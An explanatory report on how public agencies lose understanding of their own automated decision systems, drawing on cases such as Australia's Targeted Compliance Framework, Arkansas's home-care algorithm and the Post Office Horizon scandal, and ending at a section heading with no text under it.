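# When governments cannot understand their own automated systems: opacity, oversight and late detection of errors

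## What it means for an agency not to understand its own system

Governments use software to make or largely determine many decisions about individuals, such as how much pension someone receives, whether a family keeps its food assistance, and which benefit claims an inspector checks for fraud. Such software is called an automated decision system. Some systems apply rules that people wrote, such as an income limit, and others apply a scoring formula that an algorithm derived from past cases. The operator is the public agency that runs the system and is responsible for its decisions. The term includes the agency's caseworkers, managers and leaders.

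*Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) traces governments' use of automated systems to operations research after the Second World War and to early "expert systems", which encoded specialists' knowledge as logical rules. People still disagree about what counts as an automated system. In 2018, New York City convened a task force to recommend how the city should govern such systems, but for the first several months its members could not agree on a definition, or on whether it should include an Excel spreadsheet.

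Operator opacity is an agency's inability to see or understand how its own automated system reaches results. Much of the criticism of these systems concerns what the public cannot see, but the agency often cannot see much either. *ADM in the public sector*, an explainer from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, lists authorities and their own staff among those to whom such systems are often non-transparent. Operator opacity matters because the agency is best placed to notice wrong results and is the one with the power to change them.

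### From the statute to the payment letter

A hypothetical benefit shows where an agency's understanding of its system can fail. Suppose a parliament creates a heating allowance of $30 a week for anyone whose income averaged $400 a week or less over the past twelve weeks. A roofer applies. He earned $600 in each of four of those weeks and nothing in the other eight. His total of $2,400 averages $200 a week, so he qualifies, but the agency refuses him.

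The statute uses the word "average" but doesn't mention weeks without pay. A lawyer would count those weeks as zero, because the period is always twelve weeks long. To catch a mistake in how they are counted later on, an official has to know that the question exists and what the right answer is.

Policy staff next turn the statute into working instructions in a policy manual. They have written "divide total income by the number of weeks", meaning twelve. A reader who never spoke to them could take it to mean only the weeks in which the claimant had income. Only someone who compares the manual with the statute will see that the sentence has two readings and that one is unlawful.

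An analyst then drafts the business rule, the single instruction that implements this piece of policy in the software: average income equals total reported income divided by the number of weeks reported. The rule is correct for a claimant with a payslip every week. It fails for the roofer, but the analyst would have to know the data to notice. Employers send no entry for a week without wages, where the analyst might have expected a zero.

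The programmer turns the rule into code:

```
average = sum(income) / count(income)
if average <= 400 then pay 30
```

The `count` function skips blanks, so the program divides $2,400 by four and gets $600. To find the error, an official must be able to read the programming language, know how it treats a blank, and know the law. Checking the code only against the business rule would not reveal it, because the two match.

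Finally, the agency sends the roofer a letter saying that his average weekly income is $600 and the limit is $400. The caseworker who opens his file finds four payslips of $600 each, which seem to confirm the average. To find the error, she would have to go back to the statute and divide the total by twelve herself. Few people do this unprompted. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that even hearing officers, whose job is to review such decisions, tend to presume that the computer is right.

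Many real cases like the roofer's have reached the courts. Gules-Guctas, in *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, examined 71 American court dockets on disability, unemployment and nutrition benefits, and found that outcomes departed from the law when flawed data, poor design choices or the system's limits compromised the translation of statute into code. Because dockets contain only disputes that reached a court, they show how systems fail but not how often. Citron argued that programmers routinely alter policy as they translate it into code. They may do so unintentionally, just as nobody in the roofer's agency decided to exclude people with irregular work. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the erroneous rules in American benefits systems more often to mistake or inattention than to intent.

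People working in good faith can translate the same law very differently. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment in which three experienced coders independently put the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into a formal logic. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. In a study by Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024), legally trained participants encoded provisions of the same Act. A combination of manual and automated checks made the results significantly more alike, though difficulties of interpretation remained.

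Three coders are a small sample, and copyright law has more vague terms than a benefit formula does. But the numerical parts of the law can also be coded wrongly. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language designed for legislation, concerns laws that seem to need no human judgement. It argues that discrepancies and bugs still arise because the language of statutes differs so much from existing programming languages. The agency cannot always look up the right answer, because only a court can settle authoritatively what a provision means, and it does so only for provisions that someone has litigated.

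### Who holds which piece

The knowledge needed to catch the roofer's error is split among several people. The policy owner, the official responsible for the content of the rules, knows that the period is twelve weeks but has probably never opened the code. The technical team knows how `count` behaves but takes the business rule as given. If the agency bought the system, a supplier may have the code and know why it was written that way. In Arkansas, for example, the algorithm that set hours of home care came from outside the state government. The caseworker sees the payslips and the person. The agency's leader signs off the system and answers for it to parliament, usually relying on a summary. An outside auditor or ombudsman may have the power to question all of them, but arrives late and knows none of the history.

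An agency can therefore employ competent people at every step and still fail to understand its system. Such an agency lacks traceability, a documented link from each provision of law through policy and business rule to the code, and back again.

### Sources of opacity

Operator opacity and secrecy towards the public can occur separately. A tax authority may know exactly which patterns trigger an audit and keep them confidential so that people cannot evade audits. An agency can also publish its code without having anyone on staff who fully understands it. The two often coincide when a private company supplies the software, since a vendor that withholds its code from the public may also withhold it from the agency. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* points out that American open-records laws do not directly reach such vendors, and that agencies often buy systems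 in secret or with little public oversight.

The standard account of why operators fail to understand their systems comes from the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three causes in 2016. The first is deliberate concealment, usually to protect commercial interests. The second is a lack of technical literacy, when officials have access to the code but cannot read it. The third is the intrinsic complexity of learned models, whose mathematics does not resemble human reasoning and can be too complex for even experts to understand.

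Burrell wrote mainly about models. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) extended her three causes of opacity to the whole process around a model, from commissioning a system to investigating its effects. They added a fourth, unwitting opacity, which arises when the people who design, build and use a system do not think to record what they did, perhaps because they do not realise that anyone will need the record. The analyst who wrote "number of weeks reported" had a reason, but a year later nobody can say what it was. None of Burrell's causes applies, because the analyst hid nothing, any colleague could read the rule, and the arithmetic is simple. Poor documentation of this kind was also a problem in Australia's job-seeker compliance system.

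Each kind of opacity needs a different remedy. Concealment requires contract terms or legal powers, illiteracy requires staff who can read code, and intrinsic complexity requires methods of testing a model from outside. Unwitting opacity is easy to prevent but sometimes impossible to fix later, because an auditor cannot obtain a record that nobody made. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that research on explaining models may make it worse by drawing attention away from everything else that agencies should record. They also warn against recording everything indiscriminately, because auditors then cannot find what they need, whether or not anyone intended that.

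Officials also sometimes claim that a system is opaque to them when it is not. When Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers, staff blamed a "very complex algorithm". Levy and colleagues recount that the algorithm had applied the rules as decision-makers had set them. An agency's statement that it did not understand its system is therefore only weak evidence that it could not have understood it.

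### Hand-written rules and learned models

How well anyone can understand a system depends partly on where its rules came from. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems by what officials and auditors can do with them. In hand-coded systems, such as the platforms that determine eligibility for benefits in Florida, Texas and California, people wrote the decision rules. The heating allowance system is also hand-coded.

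The alternative is to have an algorithm derive the rules from data. Levy and colleagues distinguish two algorithms in this process, a training algorithm that looks for patterns in past cases and the learned model it produces, which scores new cases. Experts can inspect some learned models, which Rystrøm and colleagues call glass-box systems. For example, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using logistic regression, a statistical method that assigns a weight to each variable. An auditor can read the weights and see which facts raise a score. In black-box systems, such as deep neural networks, even experts cannot meaningfully inspect the learned logic and can only feed in cases and study the outputs.

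The typology has two further classes, both special cases of the black box. General-purpose systems are models that an outside company trained for broad use, like the one behind New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Agentic systems also take actions by themselves over a series of steps.

Even hand-written rules can be hard to understand, especially in older systems. Rystrøm and colleagues caution that thousands of intersecting rules can exceed what a person can hold in mind, and that reading a rule does not reveal how it will interact with real data. They give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which may also exclude women on maternity leave.

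*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) documents one such case, the program that the French Public Finances Directorate uses to calculate each household's income tax. Its rules took up about 90,000 lines of M, a language created in 1990 and used only for this purpose. By 1995 the directorate needed calculations that spanned tax returns from different years, which M could not express. The directorate lacked the expertise to extend M, so it worked around the problem by adding code in another language. That code grew to 35,000 lines, and staff revised both parts every year as the law changed.

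Some of M's rules were hard to guess. A box left blank on the tax form took a special undefined value rather than zero. Programmers converted this value into a number by adding zero to it, and an if-then rule with an undefined condition gave an undefined result. The rounding function added 0.50005, instead of 0.5, before cutting off the decimals. Merigoux and colleagues needed more than a year to work this out. They first typed invented cases into the government's online tax simulator and compared the answers with their own. Later, the directorate let them read the source code of its translation program on site, provided they took nothing away.

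The researchers were outsiders, so the year they took probably overstates what an insider would have needed. They do not report that anyone received a wrong tax bill. Their replacement for the old translation program matched it on every case in the directorate's test suite, but that does not show that either program follows the Tax Code. Although the directorate had by then published most of the rules and the system contained no machine learning, it was obscure because of an ageing language, lost expertise and thirty years of amendments. Patient work can still recover hand-written rules, whereas no amount of reading a large neural network yields a rule that one could compare with a statute.

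### Discovery time and correction time

The time a fault lasts has two parts. Discovery time runs from the first wrong decision until someone at the agency running the system recognises the fault, and correction time runs from then until the fault stops producing wrong decisions.

Suppose the agency's first wrong refusal is the roofer's, on 4 March 2024. On 2 September a caseworker handling his appeal divides by twelve, pays him and closes the file, thinking the refusal was a one-off. On 3 February 2025 a policy officer reads several successful appeals together, asks the technical team about blank weeks and recognises the fault. The corrected software goes live on 28 April. Discovery time is 48 weeks and correction time is 12 weeks. If the fault produces forty wrong refusals a week, 1,920 people lose the allowance before anyone at the agency knows why, and another 480 lose it while the agency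 prepares the repair. Neither interval includes the time needed to pay them back.

Discovery time did not end when the roofer realized in March that something was wrong, or when the caseworker corrected a single file. Suppose instead that the caseworker had spotted the faulty rule in September and told her manager, who did nothing until February. Discovery time would then be 26 weeks and correction time 34. Just as many people would have gone without the allowance, but for the last 34 weeks the cause would have been inaction by people who had been told, and understanding the code better would not have helped.

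## Listing automated systems and writing down their rules

An agency's first task is to list its automated decision systems and the decisions each one makes. In October 2025, staff of the Australian information commissioner, who oversees freedom of information, searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that are legally authorised to automate decisions. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, a trade-press account of the review published in January 2026, only four of the agencies disclosed that they automate decisions. Nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None of the 23 had published a policy on when and how to use automation.

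These figures cover only what agencies disclosed. The reviewers relied on published material and did not question the agencies, so an agency that disclosed nothing might have had no automated systems, might have had some and not publicised them, or might not have known whether it had any. One regulator had declared in its AI statement that it used no AI without human oversight, yet its online portal calculated fees automatically. The declaration may well have been true, since few people would call a fee calculator AI. The commissioner recommended that agencies disclose every type of automated decision, from simple calculators to machine learning. A register limited to AI would leave out the heating allowance program, even though that program is faulty.

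Self-reported lists also depend on how agencies interpret the categories. California's state government at first reported no high-risk automated systems, and in June 2026 it reported six. The totals alone don't show whether it had acquired new systems or interpreted "high-risk" differently.

An auditor who questions an agency directly can also ask for documents. In 2026, the US Treasury inspector general found that four of five AI cases at the federal tax agency had no testing documentation. Someone may have tested those systems, but the agency cannot show it without the documents. An inventory that only listed the five cases would not have revealed this problem.

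Even so, officials can only report what they believe about their systems. Services Australia, which pays social security benefits, was one of the four agencies that disclosed their automation, and the commissioner's reviewers counted its web page on the subject as good practice. Two months before the reviewers' search, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) had described how Services Australia and the employment department unlawfully cancelled the income support of 964 people through an automated step that both agencies had assumed was lawful.

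### What the Targeted Compliance Framework automates

The Targeted Compliance Framework is the set of rules and software that Australia has used since July 2018 to penalise people on income support who miss appointments, job searches or other compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the policy and runs the main computer system. Private contractors that provide employment services record who missed which task. Services Australia decides on the heavier penalties and pays the benefits through its own computer system, which exchanges coded messages with the department's system.

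A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason receives a demerit. Three demerits lead to an interview with the provider, and five lead to an assessment by Services Australia. If the assessor finds the person capable of meeting the requirements, they enter the Penalty Zone, where a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and a second costs two weeks'. A third ends the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. After three months without a failure, a job seeker returns to the start of the process. The Ombudsman noted that people on the main unemployment payment already live below the poverty line, and that losing it can be catastrophic.

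In December 2024 the department commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to check whether the framework worked as law and policy required. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that about 640,000 people a month were subject to these obligations in late 2024, and that one official put non-compliance decisions at roughly 9,000 a day. An internal document listed 41 key decisions in the process. Software alone made 30 of these and played a substantial part in another seven. People made the remaining four with little help from the system.

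Deloitte concluded that it could not give the assurance the department had asked for, mainly because of the lack of traceability. Policy and technical staff both confirmed that the department had no register connecting the conditions in the statute to the business rules or the code.

### Comparing 368 rules with the code

The department had documents that catalogued more than 370 business rules but did not consistently link them to the law. Deloitte's team tried to supply the links. They compared the requirements of legislation and policy with the documented rules and looked for each rule in the code. They also traced rules in the software back to a legal source. They then rated 368 rules.

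| Rating | What it means | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully met | The rule has a clear basis in law or policy, and the code applies it as specified | 83 | 22.6% |
| Partially met | The code applies only part of the rule, or law and policy support only part of it | 192 | 52.2% |
| Not met | Law and policy do not support the rule, or the reviewers could not identify it in the software | 62 | 16.8% |
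| No evidence | The reviewers found no documentation or code that would settle the matter | 31 | 8.4% |

Each rating combines two comparisons, one between the law and the rule and one between the rule and the code, so the ratings don't show that three-quarters of the rules produce unlawful decisions. "Not met" can describe a rule that the software applies without legal authority, which may penalise people wrongly, or a lawful rule that the software lacks, which may deprive people of a protection. The total of 62 doesn't separate these cases, although officials would have to fix them in opposite ways. Deloitte did find that some rules in the lower three categories put legal requirements into effect, and it found no mechanism outside the software that fulfilled those requirements.

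Individual entries are more informative than the totals. Three of the rules protect parents who are the main carer of a child, people aged 55 and over, and people who can work only part of a normal week. If someone in one of these groups was fully meeting their requirements on the day of an incident, the software should block any new case against them, with a few exceptions for the older group. Deloitte rated the rules for parents and older people as fully met, and the rule for people with a partial capacity to work as not met. A caseworker who had seen the protection work for a parent would have no reason to suspect that it might fail for someone else.

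Other entries also show that the catalogue was a poor record. One rule lets a provider attach a notification as evidence if it dates from the 12 weeks before the incident, while another allows seven months. Two unrelated rules share a reference number. Anyone using the catalogue would need another source to find out which time limit applied.

The catalogue also mixed rules about people with rules about the software's internal operation. Under one of the latter, the software records 0 if it has not yet sent a suspension to Services Australia, 1 if it has, and a negative number if the attempts have failed. Deloitte found that more than two-thirds of the business rules were of this kind and existed to keep the system running. If so, the department needs to find a legal source for about 120 rules at most, which is far more manageable than finding one for all 368. It still cannot ignore the rest,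 because a message that fails to arrive could leave someone's payment suspended, but testing those rules and making someone responsible for them matters more than finding a legal source for each.

### Hard coding and emergency fixes

The income limit and the payment in the heating allowance program are hard-coded, meaning they are written into the software itself, where only someone who reads code will find them. The usual alternative is a rules engine, a component that stores the rules separately so that staff can replace one when the policy changes without affecting the others.

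The framework's software had a rules engine, but programmers often bypassed it. They hard-coded changes in policy and applied emergency fixes, which the department called "e-fixes". They also wrote over existing rules instead of removing them. Over the years this left duplicate and contradictory code and spread the logic for a single decision over several layers of the system. Deloitte found that in most instances nobody could establish when a rule or piece of code had changed, or whether the change matched a change in policy.

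Officials gave understandable reasons for working this way. Teams were short of time and the department had little money for maintenance, so it put off fixing known defects unless they directly affected payments. Technical staff sometimes changed the software without consulting the policy or legal teams. Some interviewees doubted that anyone could predict the full effect of a patch, because the department understood so little of the code. The French tax directorate had a test suite for its ageing software, but Deloitte found that automated tests of individual components covered less than half the code in key parts of the Australian system.

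### Long-lasting faults and a faulty repair

The Ombudsman's timeline lists five errors in the software, apart from the unlawful cancellations.

| Error | Origin | First identified | Fixed | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept people in the Penalty Zone too long | Launch, July 2018 | April 2020 | August–September 2023 | 1,165, including the next row |
| Also kept people in the Penalty Zone too long | After policy changes in December 2020 | June 2021 | August–September 2023 | Included above |
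| Kept people in the Penalty Zone after the removal of a demerit | The repair of the two errors above | February 2024 | April 2024 | 73 |
| Put people in the Penalty Zone before their assessment was complete | Launch, July 2018 | May 2024 | June 2024 | 88 |
| Cut two days from the time people had to reconnect before cancellation | Not stated | September 2024 | Not stated | Still under investigation in November 2024 |

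Deloitte gives different dates for the errors in the first two rows. It reports that both errors dated from July 2018 and went undetected for over five years, until the department's own checks uncovered them in July 2023. According to the Ombudsman's timeline, which also mentions those checks, the department's IT staff identified the older error in April 2020 and the other in June 2021.

The disagreement greatly affects what one can conclude about opacity. By Deloitte's dates, the older error took five years to discover and a month or two to correct. By the Ombudsman's dates, it took 21 months to discover and more than three years to correct. The two accounts would be consistent if IT staff had recorded the errors but the people running the programme had not learned of them, or had not understood what they meant, until 2023. Deloitte found a list of bugs with no clear owner and no documented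 resolution, and in one passage it calls the long-running problems "partially concealed", but neither source confirms this explanation. If it is right, a rule about who must be told of errors would have saved more time than a better description of the code.

There is no such conflict over the premature entries into the Penalty Zone. That error lasted nearly six years before anyone noticed it.

Deloitte objected to calling these problems defects, because in most cases the software did what its designers had specified. The designers had mistranslated the law in 2018, as the analyst did with the heating allowance.

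The department's own repair caused the error that affected 73 people. In August and September 2023, programmers released the fix for the overlong stays in the Penalty Zone. The new code failed to release people from the zone when staff removed one of their demerits, and it imposed 99 wrong penalties in the roughly six months before the department noticed. Deloitte found no evidence that the technical teams could have foreseen this, but it did find lapses in regression testing, in which staff rerun known cases after a change to check that nothing else has changed. One of the catalogued rules covers what should happen when staff remove a demerit from someone in the Penalty Zone. Deloitte still rated that rule only partially met in 2025, a year after the second repair.

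### Reconstructing a decision after the event

When someone disputes a penalty, the department has to explain it. It has no record linking the decision to the rules that produced it, so staff work backwards through the software and related records to see how the result came about. Deloitte calls this case reconstruction, and found that the department's assurance work relied on it.

Reconstructing a decision is slow, and someone has to pick the case first. Nobody systematically reviewed the decisions that went against job seekers, and the software could not identify all of them. Reconstruction is also less reliable for older decisions. To explain a penalty from 2019, staff need the rules that applied at the time, but the department often couldn't establish when its rules had changed.

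Some information about decisions cannot be reconstructed. The Act reserves certain judgements for the head of the department, called the Secretary, or an official she delegates to. Deloitte asked for records of people making those judgements and received none, a severe case of what Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity. Without such records, a tribunal would find it hard to establish who made a decision, if anyone did, or what that person considered.

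Interviews could not fill the gap either. Officials frequently referred the reviewers to written procedures that required a person to check each case before a penalty, but the software did not work that way. The Secretary had publicly acknowledged problems of this kind, yet senior officials directly responsible for the programme were still unaware of them in May 2025. If those officials had been sent a questionnaire about their system, they would have described it incorrectly in good faith.

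### The law changed and the software did not

Until April 2022, the Act required the Secretary to cancel a job seeker's payment for a third failure in the Penalty Zone. If the job seeker had persistently failed to meet the obligations and had no reasonable excuse, the Secretary "must" impose the penalty. In practice, an official at Services Australia considered the excuse. If the official rejected it and recorded the failure, the software cancelled the payment immediately.

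On 8 April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may". An official who rejected a person's excuse now also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in that person's circumstances. The memorandum accompanying the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment and turns up later the same day.

The agencies changed neither the software nor the officials' procedure, so officials went on considering only the excuse, and the software went on cancelling payments as soon as they recorded a failure. The Ombudsman found that 964 people had their income support unlawfully cancelled in this way before the department paused such cancellations in July 2024. Some of them might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances, and the department has been reviewing the decisions one by one.

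The department told the Ombudsman that it had never meant to change anything and that the amendment was supposed to bring the law closer to existing practice. Its policy team knew that the software cancelled payments automatically and assumed that the legal team knew too. The legal team assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording implied, and did not consider how the amendment would affect automated cancellations. The legal team later said that the new provision had never been designed to support them.

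Services Australia nearly caught the problem a year before the law changed. In April 2021 it received a draft of the bill, asked for more detail about the removal of "must", and said a meeting with the department was "critically important". The two agencies met four days later. The department wrote afterwards that the bill would support existing processes and that, as it understood, Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work. The Ombudsman saw no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

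Routine checks did not reveal the problem. The department tested its software against its business rules, which had not changed. Services Australia's quality checks did cover whether decisions had support in legislation, but the Ombudsman thought they were unlikely to have caught the cancellations, because the agency assumed the cancellations were lawful. The problem came to light by chance in September 2023, when outside lawyers advising the department on another question pointed it out. The discovery time was therefore about 17 months.

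The same amending Act required the Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a legal instrument on natural justice, freedom from bias and transparency in online employment services. The department worked on a draft in 2022 and 2023, then postponed the instrument to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions, which followed a royal commission into Robodebt. That earlier scheme had unlawfully calculated welfare debts by averaging people's income. By August 2025 the Secretary had still not issued the framework. The Ombudsman thought the framework's safeguards could have reduced the risk of the unlawful cancellations, although the department maintained that most of the protections in the draft already existed.

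### One row of a traceability table

Deloitte recommended that the department set up a traceability register. In its simplest form, this is a table where each row traces one provision from the statute to the code. The table below shows the row for cancellations, with its fields listed vertically. The middle column is based on the Ombudsman's account of what the agencies did, and its business rule is inferred from that account. The right-hand column illustrates what the row could have contained after the amendment.

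| Link | As the agencies left it | As it could have read from 8 April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 42AF(2)(d): the Secretary *must* cancel | Section 42AF(2)(d): the Secretary *may* cancel |
| Policy | Decide whether the person has a reasonable excuse. If not, cancel | Decide on the excuse. If there is none, decide whether cancellation is appropriate for this person |
| Business rule | Third failure in the Penalty Zone and no excuse: cancel | Third failure, no excuse and a recorded decision to cancel: cancel |
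| Code | Cancels when an official records the failure | Takes no action until an official records a decision and the reasons for it |
| Test | Compares the software with the business rule | A person with no excuse misses a morning appointment and attends that afternoon. The payment continues unless an official decides to cancel it |
| Owner | The policy and legal teams each rely on the other | One named policy official, with a named contact for the law and for each agency's software |

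In a working register, the code entry would also give the file and version, and every entry would have a start date, so staff could look up the rule that applied on any given day.

The test needs the most care, because a test derived from the business rule will pass whenever the code matches that rule, even if both depart from the law. In this example, the test comes from the memorandum to the bill, and the old software would have failed it on the first day.

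The register is useful when the law changes, because an official can look up a section, such as 42AF(2), and find every rule that depends on it. In this case, the search would have returned the one-week and two-week penalties as well as the cancellations, because they depend on the same word. The department paused those penalties in March 2025, eight months after it paused the cancellations.

It's less certain that a register would have prevented the 964 cancellations. Deloitte considers the absence of traceability "overwhelmingly" the most important root cause of the framework's problems. But the policy team already knew what the software did and believed that the amendment called for no change. The same people might have typed "may" into the statute column and left the other entries alone. A register does, however, require a named person to write a new test and sign it. That would probably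 have exposed the disagreement between the two teams, provided the person signing had read the new provision and not just the department's description of it.

A register also costs money to maintain, and an outdated one may be worse than none because people will trust it. The department could limit the work by starting with the rules that can stop or reduce a payment.

### How reliable the review is

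Deloitte carried out an advisory review, not an audit, so it did not follow auditing standards or give a formal audit opinion. It also did not examine whether individual decisions were lawful. It was the Ombudsman who found that the cancellations were unlawful.

Deloitte acknowledged that its rule mapping was partly subjective and advised readers to treat the figures as qualitative. For example, two entries in the list describe practically the same rule, that the software must block a provider from opening a case against someone who was under no obligation at the time, and display a warning. One is rated "fully met" and the other "no evidence". A second team might well have reached totals quite different from 83 and 192, but it would be surprising if they found most of the rules in good order, given what the department's own staff said about their documentation.

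The current version of the report, dated 26 September 2025, replaced one dated 4 July that had errors in its citations, reference list and summary of a court case about Robodebt. Deloitte states that the corrections do not affect its findings. That is plausible for the findings about the software, which draw on interviews, internal documents and the code, and rely little on the academic literature. However, the interviews and documents appear only as reference numbers, so outside readers cannot check them.

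Other errors remain in Deloitte's report. Deloitte calculated monthly averages for demerits and suspensions by dividing the quarterly totals by four instead of three. Its timeline lists the Act that changed "must" to "may" as commencing in July 2021, nine months too early, though another passage correctly gives the year as 2022. Deloitte and the Ombudsman also describe the unlawful cancellations differently. Deloitte found no documented evidence that an official had reviewed the cases at all, while the Ombudsman reported that officials did consider people's excuses and omitted only the second question.

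The most misleading figure in the review is a detected error rate below 0.01%. Deloitte gets it by dividing the 1,326 people known to have suffered from the software errors by the whole caseload over five years. It compares this rate favourably with human data entry and concludes that it does not justify suspending the framework altogether. But the rate counts only detected errors, and Deloitte itself says the system's errors are hard to find. Most people in the caseload were also never near the Penalty Zone, so these errors could not have affected them. The figure also leaves out the 964 cancellations, even though the error rate was 100% among people who lost their payments under that provision between April 2022 and July 2024.

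The central finding is nevertheless sound. The Ombudsman reached similar conclusions from different evidence, and the department accepted in its reply that neither the original 2018 design nor the 2022 changes had properly translated the law into decisions and software.

### Recovering rules from old code with language models

An agency with undocumented software could have its staff read the code and write down the rules, but this may take years. Language models can read code much faster. Deloitte's review combined a manual review of the code with tools built on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, to assess whether the code could be matched to the department's requirements. The tools ran in the department's own cloud environment, so Deloitte could use them without sending the code to an outside service.

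The results show little about how well the model performed. Deloitte describes where the tools ran and what they were for, but doesn't report how often they read the code correctly or separate their contribution from that of the human reviewers. When a rule is rated "no evidence", the code may not exist, or the model and the reviewers may both have missed it. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and its successors are much better at programming, so a poor result in 2025 would not have shown that current models fail. Even a good result would not have shown how well they handle other systems.

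The most promising use of a model is to fill in the part of the traceability table that describes what the code does, because people can check the answer. Suppose a model analyzes the heating allowance program and outputs a rule that leaves out weeks without pay. An official can enter the roofer's four payslips and see whether the result is $600. Staff could also use the model's rules to predict the outcomes of several thousand past cases, and compare the predictions with what the software decided. Every mismatch would point to a rule that the model got wrong or missed. Merigoux and colleagues worked out the French tax rules in a similar way, but by hand and with invented tax returns. The method can still miss mistakes, because the cases tried may not include rare combinations of circumstances. Several of the Australian errors affected fewer than a hundred people.

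Whether a rule matches the law is harder to check, because there may be no agreed answer. The three experienced coders of the Australian Copyright Act seldom agreed with each other, so a model that disagreed with one of them would not necessarily be wrong. A model could still usefully list the places where the code and the statute seem to differ, as long as a lawyer then decides which differences matter. In April 2022, such a list could have shown that the statute now gave officials a choice and the software did not.

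The reasons behind a rule often cannot be recovered. Code can show that a program waits five days before acting, but if nobody recorded whether the five days came from a regulation, a minister's promise or a programmer's guess, a model can only generate a plausible explanation. This is dangerous in a traceability table, where an invented legal source looks the same as a real one. An agency that uses a model to draft the table should leave the statute entry blank until a named official has found and read the provision.

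## Getting knowledge and access from suppliers

Deloitte's reviewers could at least read the Australian department's code. Many agencies don't have the code for their systems, because they bought the software or pay a company to run it. The agency is still responsible for the decisions, but the people who understand the software work for the supplier. When a claimant or a judge asks how a decision was made, an official has to ask the supplier and then decide whether to believe the answer.

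American states often buy the tools that set how much help disabled people receive at home. The federal government doesn't prescribe a particular tool, and in 2016 about 28 states used off-the-shelf ones, according to Brown, Richardson and colleagues in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*.

### How Arkansas calculated hours of home care

Bradley Ledgerwood, who lives in rural Arkansas, has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and move. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, used to pay his parents for 56 hours of care a week, based on a nurse's assessment. Brown and colleagues report that after the state switched to an algorithm, Medicaid paid for only 32 hours, although his condition had not changed.

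The algorithm used a method called Resource Utilization Groups. An assessor asked each person a long list of questions about their health and daily life. The software used some of the answers to place the person in a group with supposedly similar needs, and each group came with a fixed number of hours of help. An answer changed someone's hours only if it moved them into a different group. The assessor no longer decided how much help a person received, even if they saw that the person needed more.

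*The Automated Administrative State* describes an amputee who lost hours of care because his form recorded no "foot problems". The entry was accurate, so an official who checked the form against his condition would have found nothing wrong. She would have found the fault only if she knew that the software treated the absence of foot problems as a sign that he needed less care.

Litigation revealed other errors. The software left out problems caused by diabetes, which the algorithm's designers had meant it to count, and it handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. Officials could have found both errors by comparing the code with the designers' specification. That comparison might not have revealed the amputee's problem, which may have been in the specification itself.

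*The Automated Administrative State* reports that the new system hurt nearly half of Arkansas's Medicaid recipients, presumably meaning nearly half of those receiving home care. Some severely disabled people spent hours alone without access to food, a toilet or medicine. When recipients sued, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked, and the algorithm's authors and the software vendors could not or would not explain it. Under cross-examination, the agency and its partners conceded that they had missed the errors the recipients found and often lacked the expertise to find them. A federal court then barred the state from using the system.

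The evidence for the officials' first admission comes partly from an interview with the recipients' lawyer, who was not neutral, but the article also cites the trial transcript. In any case, the recipients' side found errors that the agency had missed, so people could understand the system. If the agency had employed someone who knew what to ask, it could have put the same questions to its supplier before it cut anyone's hours.

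### Walcheren's fraud-detection system

In 2020, officials in Walcheren, a region in the south-west of the Netherlands, found they could not explain how their fraud-detection system reached its results.

Complaints are less likely to expose a fault in a fraud-detection system than in the one in Arkansas, where Ledgerwood knew that he had lost 24 hours a week and could complain. A fraud-detection system, like the model that Rotterdam used on its welfare recipients, typically picks people for investigation. Someone picked wrongly may never learn that software was involved, and an inspector who finds no fraud will probably treat the case as an ordinary false alarm. Finding faults therefore depends more on whether officials can examine the system themselves. If they can't explain a result, they also can't tell an innocent person why they were investigated.

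### Horizon and the missing money

Horizon is the accounting system of the Post Office, a state-owned British company. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, have used it since 2000 to record sales, bill payments and other business. The computer company ICL, later absorbed by Fujitsu, designed and ran the system for the Post Office.

Every four or five weeks, a subpostmaster compares the cash and stock in the branch with the amounts Horizon calculates should be there. If Horizon's figure is higher, the branch has a shortfall. The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for shortfalls, and Horizon's figures largely determined whom it pursued for money, dismissed or took to court. Prosecutors wrongly charged around 1,000 people, some of whom went to prison (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*).

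In 2017 more than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and the High Court held a trial on whether the Horizon software was reliable. Mr Justice Fraser's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) gives the most detailed account of what Fujitsu and the Post Office each knew about the software. One witness, Mr Latif, had transferred £2,000 between two terminals in his branch, and the money had vanished from the accounts. The Post Office's witness replied that this could not have happened if Latif had followed the correct steps. Latif knew the steps well, since the Post Office had used him to train other subpostmasters, and the judge believed him.

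### What Fujitsu's staff wrote down

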